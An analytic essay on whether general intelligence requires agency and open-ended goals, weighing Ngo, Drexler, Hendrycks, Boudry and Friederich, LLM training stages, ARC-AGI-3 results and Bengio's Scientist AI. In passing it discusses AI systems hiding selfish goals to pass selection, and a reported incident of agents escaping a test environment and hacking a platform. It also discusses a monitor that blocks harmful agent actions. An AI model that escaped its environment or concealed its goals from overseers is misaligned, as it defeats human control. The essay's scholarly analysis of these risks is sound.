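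Comparing flying animals would have shown that some features aren't necessary for flight. Bats, for example, fly without feathers. But the comparison could never have shown that flapping is unnecessary, because every flying animal flaps. Animals move by contracting and relaxing muscles attached to their bodies, and none has evolved a propeller. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley realised that a machine could use a fixed wing to hold itself up and a separate device to push itself forward. He needed a theory of what the wing was doing, which he couldn't have got by watching more birds. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich similarly observe in *The Selfish Machine?* that aircraft designs come partly from trial and error and partly from an explicit understanding of physics.

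Engineers may still need to keep some biological features. Aeroplanes kept wings but dropped flapping, along with eating, nesting and fear of predators. Flapping came from the way animals are built, whereas anything heavier than air needs some way to generate lift in order to fly.

No theory of intelligence is as good as the theory of flight, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues is a start. It suggests that intelligence requires a world model, as a bird's flight requires wings. Wanting to stay alive seems more incidental, like a bird's fear of hawks. It is harder to say whether intelligence requires goal-directedness, because many of the tasks people want done consist of bringing about an outcome in unfamiliar circumstances. However, nobody has shown that such tasks require a goal with no end point.

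### What developers select for

In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler explains why he expects AI to lack many features of organisms. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and every living thing descends from an unbroken chain of copying billions of years long. Anything that failed to maintain itself dropped out of the chain. Self-preservation was therefore a precondition for everything else, and animals' mental abilities evolved because they served survival and reproduction.

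AI developers select for usefulness at several levels. Training keeps the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that reduce errors. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently, and the data and training procedures that reliably lead to useful behaviour. None of these steps rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler describes which features this kind of selection leaves optional.

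| Feature | Why organisms need it | How an AI system can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The species would die out | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | They have to grow, heal and learn | Developers can update it from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends their contribution to evolution | Users can start it when they need it |
| Action in the world | They must act to survive | It can persist without acting and respond without taking the initiative |
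| Goals as an organising principle | All their abilities serve fitness | It can learn abilities without having goals of its own |

He concludes that AI systems show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a prompt or a role. He accepts that they can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways because of reinforcement learning, imitation of the people whose writing they learned from, a design that maintains persistent goals, or a company's pursuit of profit. But he thinks this behaviour depends on particular conditions that developers can change, whereas a drive that organised the whole system would be much harder to remove.

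Drexler is persuasive about what training rewards, but a search such as training or evolution can produce things it doesn't reward. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. They pursue comfort, status and affection, which helped their ancestors reproduce, even when doing so leaves them childless. The human case supports Ngo here because it shows how far the result of a search can depart from what the search selected for. So we can't infer that a model lacks a goal merely because the goal is missing from its training objective.

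Usefulness may also require some of the properties in dispute. Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, which people have bred for traits that would be a handicap in the wild. Dairy cattle, for example, give far more milk than their ancestors did and depend on farmers to look after them. The comparison works well for survival drives but less well for agency. A sheepdog is obedient and relies on its owner for food, yet it can keep a flock together on unfamiliar ground, even when the sheep try to scatter. Breeders changed what dogs pursue, but dogs still pursue goals. Breeders did start with wolves, which were already agents, while AI training starts with random numbers. But a farmer values the dog because it gets the sheep into the pen however they behave, and a company may value an AI system for the same reason. Selection for usefulness is therefore likely to favour goal-directedness wherever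 customers want results. The goals need not be open-ended, since a sheepdog's task ends once the sheep are in the pen.

Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. He says people who expect dangerous autonomous agents must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become one. He needs to show only that some designs and paths of development keep capable systems bounded and steerable, which a single success would establish.

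This is logically correct, but it counts only against the claim of necessity, which Ngo doesn't make. A bounded design can exist without becoming the usual one, just as electric cars existed in 1900 but most cars in 1950 still ran on petrol. The burden of proof also shifts when the subject is safety. If one badly designed agent could cause a catastrophe, anyone who wants to reassure us has to show that nobody will build it, which is also a universal claim. Drexler says explicitly that he is not claiming capable AI is automatically safe.

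### Whether competition selects for selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disagrees with Drexler about where selection leads. His 2023 argument, as Boudry and Friederich present it, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later versions. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and to hand over more and more decisions to them. He expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. He also expects the process to move much faster than it does in biology, because digital generations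 can be very short.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Dogs vary, they inherit their traits, and some have many more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Natural selection usually leads to selfishness when it is blind. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind, but his premises don't include that condition.

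Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by whether humans control reproduction. House cats are therefore only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far, since GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money, they would have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

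A market could still produce dangerous systems that no single company intended. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, in which competing airlines became much safer. Passengers prefer airlines that don't crash, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects security may go out of business. The costs of the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They also note that AI has a far wider range of uses than aviation, which makes it harder to regulate, and that engineers understand AI much less well than they understand aeroplanes. On the second point, they note that breeders managed to select the traits they wanted for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous.

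The aviation example is encouraging, but it relies on customers who, like airline passengers, suffer when the product fails. A firm that buys a ruthless negotiating system may profit from it while strangers are harmed, and then the firm's preferences won't make the system safer. Liability and regulation would have to, and Boudry and Friederich include both among the conditions for their optimism.

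They also consider an AI that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness to pass. They think this explanation is nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. That is a fair objection to the idea that selection gradually builds up selfishness. But, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a system that acquires an unwanted goal in some other way and then conceals it.

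Ngo's argument doesn't require AI to be selfish, however. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might breed AI systems to kill. The outcome depends on what the breeders want. If shareholders want a system that raises the share price year after year, by any legal means it can find, then domestication will produce the open-ended agent that worries Ngo, even without a survival instinct.

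Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* has the same gap. Boudry distinguishes two things that people call goals. Evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that persist across contexts and involve a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it. Digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the context, and they sit idle when they have no request to answer. "Maximise shareholder value" fits neither description, because it implies no sense of self and is broad. Boudry also argues that a language model only appears to deceive, since its survival isn't at stake. This may be right as biology, but the distinction would do little to help the person deceived. Readers of the essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals over short periods, and pointed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing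 AI models. An attack like that requires a system to pursue a goal persistently, whether or not it cares about itself.

### A person or a society

So far "human intelligence" has meant the intelligence of a person. But no single person can do nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans can. A surgeon can't usually design a bridge or translate Tamil, and life is too short to learn everything. A large society can do all of these things through division of labour and culture that accumulates across generations.

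The timing suggests that culture matters a great deal. According to Klotz, *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and the earliest archaeological evidence of symbolic thought and complex tools is about 77,000 years old. People with brains much like ours then lived for tens of thousands of years without writing, algebra or chemistry. A child born in that period could presumably have learned calculus in a modern school.

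Ngo himself emphasised culture in 2021, in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. He argued that human and chimpanzee brains are so similar, and evolved from a common ancestor so quickly, that a major change in the underlying algorithms is unlikely. In his view chimpanzees have some general intelligence, but it wasn't selected for the skills that a modern economy values, because chimpanzees had no accumulating culture in which a talent for technology would be an advantage. Culture accumulates only if each generation copies the last one accurately enough, so a few small adaptations for learning from others could have had enormous effects. Ngo added that AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he doesn't expect them to make a similar leap later.

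These remarks weaken his 2019 argument, at least as it applies to unity. If much of what we call human intelligence belongs to a society, then the best example of very broad competence is a population of specialists with libraries and schools. It has no central mind and no single goal. Some of its competence lies in textbooks, maps and tables of logarithms, which have no goals at all.

Every member of a human society is already a general agent. Porters, radiographers and surgeons have narrow jobs, but if the power fails during an operation, they all understand what has happened and can improvise together because they share a language and a great deal of ordinary knowledge. Most could have trained for one of the other jobs. Drexler's services would divide the work among systems that might lack this common background. An ant colony is closer to that arrangement, and it has nothing like general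 intelligence. Human societies and firms therefore can't show that narrow parts would be enough for general intelligence, or that it doesn't require agents.

Individuals provide some evidence about open-ended goals, because there are billions of them and they differ. In his exchange with Shah, Ngo described chief executives as the most "maximiser-like" humans, with clear measures of success and a very wide range of possible actions. Most people are less like maximisers. A retired engineer who wants a quiet garden and visits from her grandchildren still has general intelligence, and may well be cleverer than the person who now runs her old company. If general intelligence depended on unlimited ambition, contented people should be conspicuously bad at learning new things. But they all have goals, many of which extend over decades. The human case therefore supports a link between general intelligence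 and both goal-directedness and long horizons more strongly than it supports a link with unlimited goals.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Ngo's argument also assumes that humans are an example of general intelligence. Most writers agree that they are. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and contrast them with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but has no general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes humans as the textbook example within a common picture that ranks all minds on one scale. One dissenter, the psychologist Pinker, considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless, except for the statistical factor that underlies IQ scores.

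Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has denied for years that humans have general intelligence. The Next Web (2024) quoted him as saying that human intelligence is "nowhere near general". He repeated the point on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. LeCun said that humans only seem general to themselves. He said we are bad at chess, for example, because we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

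Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that humans had invented chess than by how well they play it, and pointed out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had produced science and the Boeing 747.

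LeCun and three colleagues answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, yet writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult. Bats navigate by echo far better than humans can. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, they say, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We don't notice the problems we can't handle because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

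If general intelligence means competence at every possible problem, Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans don't have it, and Ngo loses his only example. But Ngo and Drexler are arguing about systems that could do nearly all human cognitive work. Using humans to define that range of tasks is circular only if we then treat human success at those tasks as evidence that humans are generally intelligent. A system that covered the whole range would matter enormously even if it never learned to navigate by echolocation, as bats do.

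Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet in principle. A simple program could generate every possible program in order of length, run each for longer and longer, and keep the first one that fits the data. With unlimited time and memory, it would eventually find a program for any computable pattern, and nobody would call it an agent with open-ended goals. It would also be useless, because the search could take billions of years. Humans are interesting because they learn so much in a few decades, and capacity in principle doesn't explain how they do it.

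LeCun's point about specialisation affects what we can infer from the human case. If evolution specialised us for living as social animals on this planet, our ambition and rivalry may be part of that specialisation, like flapping in birds. LeCun similarly concludes that an intelligent thing need not want to dominate. But he also says intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. On that account, an intelligent system must be able to pursue a goal, but someone else can choose the goal and decide when the work is finished.

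## Language models as a possible second case

In 2019 Ngo could say without much argument that humans were the only known general intelligence. Large language models have made that disputable. They draft contracts, prove theorems and fix software, and they acquired much of this ability by predicting text that people had written. If they count as general, they test Ngo's premises that the only known general intelligence is an agent and that general intelligence comes from open-ended interaction with the world.

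### What each stage of training adds

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives three bits. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. The model's output at this stage doesn't affect what text it receives, so it never has to act.

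The second stage relies increasingly on reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers first used this mainly to make chatbots helpful and polite. They now also use it on mathematics with checkable answers and on multi-step tasks where the model runs code, reads the errors, tries again and gets a score only at the end. The model learns by acting, although the developers choose the tasks and each task ends.

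Pretraining alone gives a language model many abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 and trained without reinforcement learning, could translate, answer factual questions and pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It was much worse at following a plain instruction or working through a long problem. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. It also began to write longer solutions and to go back and correct its steps.

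It is less clear whether the second stage creates abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models they came from solved as many problems or more when given hundreds. A pretrained model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, so it already has the ability but is too unreliable to be useful. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found later that year that much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the original had not solved in any attempt. The second stage therefore probably creates some abilities and makes others more reliable.

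Reliability matters most for long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 0.5 per cent of jobs. Raising its accuracy per step to 99 per cent lets it finish about 60 per cent. A modest improvement per step can therefore look like a new ability to act as an agent.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that most of the intelligence in AI systems comes from large predictive models. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He compared GPT-3.5 to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift was the pretrained predictor, which he said had taken 99.9 per cent of the computation, and the adapter turned it into a useful chatbot.

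A training stage's share of computation is a poor measure of its importance, however. People spend 17 years learning to see, move and understand speech before they spend 40 hours learning to drive. The lessons would be hopeless without those years, but people still need them to drive safely. The share has also changed. xAI said in 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Barak's view fits the breadth of what models know better than it fits their recent progress on long tasks.

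### Whether a passive learner can learn to act

Psychologists have their own version of this dispute. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other around in a carrier, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while the carried kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop visual skills.

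Hein and colleagues later let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The same kitten passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so the carrier hadn't simply made it timid. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the original result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues showed toy cars racing on a track to kittens that couldn't walk around, and these kittens did learn to perceive depth. Perhaps the carried kittens in the original experiment had stopped paying attention. Walking may be a good way to keep a kitten interested, but not the only way for it to learn.

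The passengers also lacked any record of the decisions that moved the scene they saw. A language model gets many such records from text, because people write down what they tried, why they tried it and what happened.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment from records like these. The usual objection is that observation alone reveals correlations and not causes. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but holding up the needle won't stop the storm, and you find that out by trying it.

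The task in their first experiment resembles operating a machine with five dials, A to E, in which turning one dial may move others. The connections change in every round. The system gets five tries at the dials, and then it must make one of them, say E, read as high as possible. In training, it only learned to predict the moves of an expert who tried every dial in turn, worked out the connections and then chose the best move. It never operated the machine itself during training.

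Lampinen and colleagues removed every round in which D affected E, even indirectly, from the training data. They then had the system choose its own moves on machines in which D was the main influence on E. The system tried D, detected its effect and used it, scoring close to the maximum, whereas a system that had memorised which dials work would have ignored D. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever move had produced the highest reading. In a harder version with ten dials, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the system tried only those five, even for combinations absent from its training data.

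They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. It chose among objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, without being told which of these features determined the reward. It could alter an object to test a guess. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the feature that determined the reward was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still discover when the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

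The system had to act to discover how a new machine worked, and the follow-up tests confirmed that watching wasn't enough, but it didn't have to act to learn how to make such discoveries. This counts against the claim that only an active learner can acquire an experimenter's skills. It also fits Drexler's view, because five turns on a machine is a bounded task.

The experiments were small, though. The machines had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, while an economy or a living cell has many of both. The training data also contained competent experiments to imitate, and Lampinen and colleagues chose the examples for Chinchilla's prompt partly by how well they worked. The researchers expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that only watch. A passive learner, for instance, may never see what happens after the mistakes it tends to make,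 because the expert doesn't make them.

### The case for learning from experience

A stronger argument for action is that a system can't learn from existing text what nobody has yet found out. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that language models trained on human data have become remarkably general, but argue that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) explains that they think progress from human data alone is slowing.

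Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated around a hundred million more by trial and error, while a program checked each step. The checker matters a great deal because a proof can be verified quickly and with certainty, whereas testing a new drug might take ten years and give an unclear result.

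Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from months or years of continuous experience rather than short, separate conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise and adjust its advice based on the results. This would add persistence and a long horizon, two of the properties Drexler considers optional, but it would not require an open-ended goal. AlphaProof, for example, learned from a vast amount of experience, and its task was to prove the theorem it was given.

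Sutton has argued for years that general methods with enough computing power beat methods that depend on human insight. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes this "bitter lesson" as foundational in reinforcement learning. But the lesson doesn't by itself favour action over prediction, because pretraining is also a general method that improves with computing power. Pretraining also produced most of the generality that Silver and Sutton now want to build on. Their argument is about how to get past human knowledge, while the human case raises the earlier question of how a system reaches the human range at all. Pretraining has done better at this than most people in 2019 expected.

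### Unfamiliar games

If language models can only repeat patterns from text, they should do badly in an interactive world whose rules nobody has explained. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, tests this. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to new environments.

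The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a player who wins with extra actions loses marks. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

OpenAI's models did very badly at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. The harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, was part of the problem. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. The model had a record of its moves and a few brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it,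 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games while producing a sixth as much text.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games that it keeps largely out of public view, with both kinds of harness.

| Model and games | Harness that keeps only visible notes | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

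Only scores in the same row can be fairly compared, because the games differ between the rows and OpenAI itself ran the second test of Sol. Even in the bottom row, Astra's best scores in the two harnesses came at different levels of reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent as if they came from the same test. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the more generous harness with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the other.

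That headline overstates the case a little. The harness preserves what the model has worked out but contains no knowledge of the games, and with similar help Sol still scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly, but if their memory returned, we wouldn't say it accounted for all of their intelligence.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. In the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to separate humans from AI even after AI systems began to win.

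In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. One entry gave the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way the player faced. In another setup, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and then modelled the guards' patrols. Richens and colleagues had to infer a world model from a system's choices, but Astra wrote down a good part of its model.

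So Astra acted, inferred a goal, planned for it and kept useful memories until the game was over. The test required it to persist within a game, but not to carry an aim from one game into the next. ARC Prize adds that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings, and doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

The result can't settle Barak's disagreement with Silver and Sutton either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model draws on pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment (making a model do what people intend). Its score is good evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar interactive tasks without an open-ended goal, but we can't infer much from it about how much of that ability came from prediction.

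### Whether these systems are already general

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that language models are already a second case of general intelligence. They define general intelligence in the usual way, by the cognitive tasks that humans can do. They then ask for the kind of evidence that we accept from other people, since we decide that a colleague understands accounting without looking inside her head. Erika Johnson, in a University of California article, describes three tiers of this evidence: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

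They agree that these models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even a coding agent usually starts only when someone gives it a task. But they say "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers only when asked. If they are right about both points, a general intelligence without goals of its own already exists, and the strongest version of the agency claim is false.

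Philosophers attacked both points in the discussion at Daily Nous. Will Conner suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and said the oracle comparison is no answer to anyone who holds this view. He is right that an example of an intelligent oracle assumes the point in dispute. But "form new goals" can mean forming goals within a session or forming goals that outlast it. Astra formed a new goal of the first kind whenever it worked out that it had to move a block on to a target, but it formed none of the second kind, and somebody else had started the session. The range of human cognitive tasks clearly demands the first ability, but apart from running one's own life, it's much harder to think of a task that demands the second.

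Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour can't establish intelligence, because a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good reason to care about how a system works, but it is a weaker objection to defining intelligence by what a system can do. The unfamiliarity of the test also matters, because a table fails on any question its makers left out, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games designed to be new.

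Elisa Freschi objected that models need far more text than a child hears before learning to speak. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That reply works for performance but is weaker for learning, which is half of the definition of general intelligence used here and most of Chollet's. Astra's efficiency in new games is a stronger answer, because it suggests that very slow training can produce a system that learns quickly.

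Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence seems to shift. They begin with what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require control of a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters for Ngo's argument, because he defines artificial general intelligence as a single system at least as good as any human at nearly everything. A model could reasonably count as generally intelligent, as a teenager does, and still fall far short of that standard.

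The leading models now look general enough to count as evidence. But given what I think are a sceptic's strongest objections, we can use them as evidence only if we also ask where their generality came from.

### A copy of the first case

Language models learned from text that agents wrote. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, regards pretraining as behavioural cloning, which means training a system to copy recorded behaviour, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their expert. This would explain why models produce plans without being asked, and why people could connect them to robots and get useful control. Branwen says models show enormous agency. A critic replied that they respond to a stimulus and then stop, with no visible urge to change anything.

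Both descriptions can be accurate. To predict the next line of a police interview, a model has to represent what the suspect is trying to hide and what the detective wants to know. It can do this without wanting an acquittal, as a novelist can. But a model that can represent an agent needs little more to behave like one. If it can write the suspect's next line, it can also produce the suspect's next action if someone connects its output to the world.

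Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that models learn to reproduce the thinking of people who value their own survival and seek power, and that a suitable context can bring these patterns out. He calls this the mimicry channel and counts the patterns among the behaviours that developers can change. That seems plausible for a model that has only been pretrained, which can play a tyrant in one conversation and a nurse in the next. Reinforcement learning could make some patterns more stable, because it repeatedly rewards whatever finishes the job. Drexler replies that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often. This is a fair point about what happens between games, but within a game, training may well reward a refusal to give up.

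Language models are not an independent second case, because they learned their habits from humans and then went through training that rewards successful action. In the earlier calculation, this means there is a high chance that they would look like agents even if general intelligence did not require agency. Agent-like behaviour in a language model therefore adds very little to the evidence from humans.

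The absence of agency would be more informative, for the same reason. If a system learns from billions of pages by goal-driven people, is trained with rewards for results, and still has no standing goals, then such goals are probably not essential to what it can do. Today's models seem roughly to lack open-ended goals, though they do pursue goals within a task. Chen and colleagues' oracle is a better argument against the need for open-ended goals than against the need for goals within a task.

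A critic could object that the models' intelligence is copied from agents, who had to live in the world before there was any text to copy. This may be true of how general intelligence first arose, but it doesn't show that every general intelligence must itself be an agent. A company that trains a model in 2026 can use text that already exists.

### Understanding without imitation

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove the imitation as well. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part generates theories that could account for the data and assigns them probabilities. The other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, which can reflect uncertainty where the theories disagree.

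Suppose a company announces that its new drug is safe. Ordinary pretraining teaches a language model that companies write such sentences. Scientist AI would instead take the announcement as a fact about the company and infer what explains it. Say the drug had a 50 per cent chance of being safe beforehand, and the company would certainly make the announcement if the drug were safe but would also make it 80 per cent of the time if it were not. The announcement then raises the probability of safety to only 56 per cent. To work this out, the system has to understand that companies want to sell drugs, but it doesn't need to want anything itself.

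Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help scientists and as a safeguard against harm from other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was too high.

Lampinen's experiments give the idea some support, because they show that a system can learn what a good experiment looks like without performing any. People could then carry out the experiments that Scientist AI recommends. Silver and Sutton would presumably expect Scientist AI to fall behind agents that run millions of trials for themselves, and they may be right in fields where feedback is fast and easy to get, such as programming. A person or a simple program could also repeatedly ask Scientist AI what to do next, follow the answer and report the result, and the combination would be an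 agent even if the part that does the thinking is not.

A Scientist AI with nearly the full range of human cognitive abilities would be a clear counterexample to the claim that general intelligence must be agent-like. It would be much weaker evidence against the claim that general intelligence is agent-like by default. Bengio proposes it because he thinks the industry is heading towards agents, and keeping goals out of the design takes deliberate effort.

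## What it means for a task not to decompose

Ngo's other main argument is about the tasks themselves rather than the systems, such as humans and language models, that do them. His example is the essay he was writing at the time, *Comments on CAIS*. While drafting it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed this impression from conversations, reading and a wide range of background knowledge, and he revised it often as he wrote. He doesn't see how a collection of services would divide up the job of understanding a high-level idea or, if one service did all the understanding, how it would work with another that wrote essays or did AI safety research.

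Dividing a piece of writing between co-authors is hard for at least four different reasons, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

- Order: later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Ngo couldn't assess Drexler's argument until he had worked out what it was.
- Shared context: the parts need much of the same information. Every paragraph drew on the same impression of Drexler's views.
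- Unknown boundaries: nobody knows the right division until the work is under way. Halfway through, two objections may turn out to be the same one.
- Joint quality: nobody can tell whether a part is good without seeing the rest. A paragraph can be clear and accurate and still repeat the one before it.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Some tasks divide better than others, so it helps to have a measure of how well a task divides. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

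Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in one room halves every ten minutes, and the difference between two rooms halves every day. After two hours, a 20-degree difference between the cubicles has shrunk to about 0.005 degrees, while a 20-degree difference between the rooms is still almost 19 degrees.

Simon writes the rates of heat flow in a grid, with a row and a column for each cubicle. If he lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and the rest are zero or small. He calls such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short period, each block behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, each block depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the building.

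Work divides well when the people doing each part need to know only a little about the other parts. The engineers who design an aircraft's wings need to know how much the seats weigh, but not how the upholsterers stitch them. Ngo's essay was harder to divide, because a change in his view of one idea quickly affected what he wanted to say about the others.

Simon notes that only a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks they are common in nature. One reason is that complicated things evolve much faster if they can form from stable parts. He also suggests that nearly decomposable systems may seem common because complex systems without this structure "escape our observation and our understanding". If so, the tasks people have managed to divide are a biased sample of the tasks worth doing.

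### Steps that have to wait

Computer scientists study the order of steps in a calculation by drawing it as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. The number of gates measures the total work. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the final output, and it sets the shortest time the calculation can take, however many workers share the job.

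One worker doing one addition per step needs 1,023 steps to add up 1,024 numbers, but a large team needs only ten. The team adds the numbers in pairs to get 512 totals, adds those in pairs to get 256, and so on.

Other calculations seem to have no such shortcut. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings. After each one, the solver divides by a fixed number more than 600 digits long and keeps only the remainder. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand extra computers would not speed up the work, and nobody knows a quicker way without factoring the long number. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

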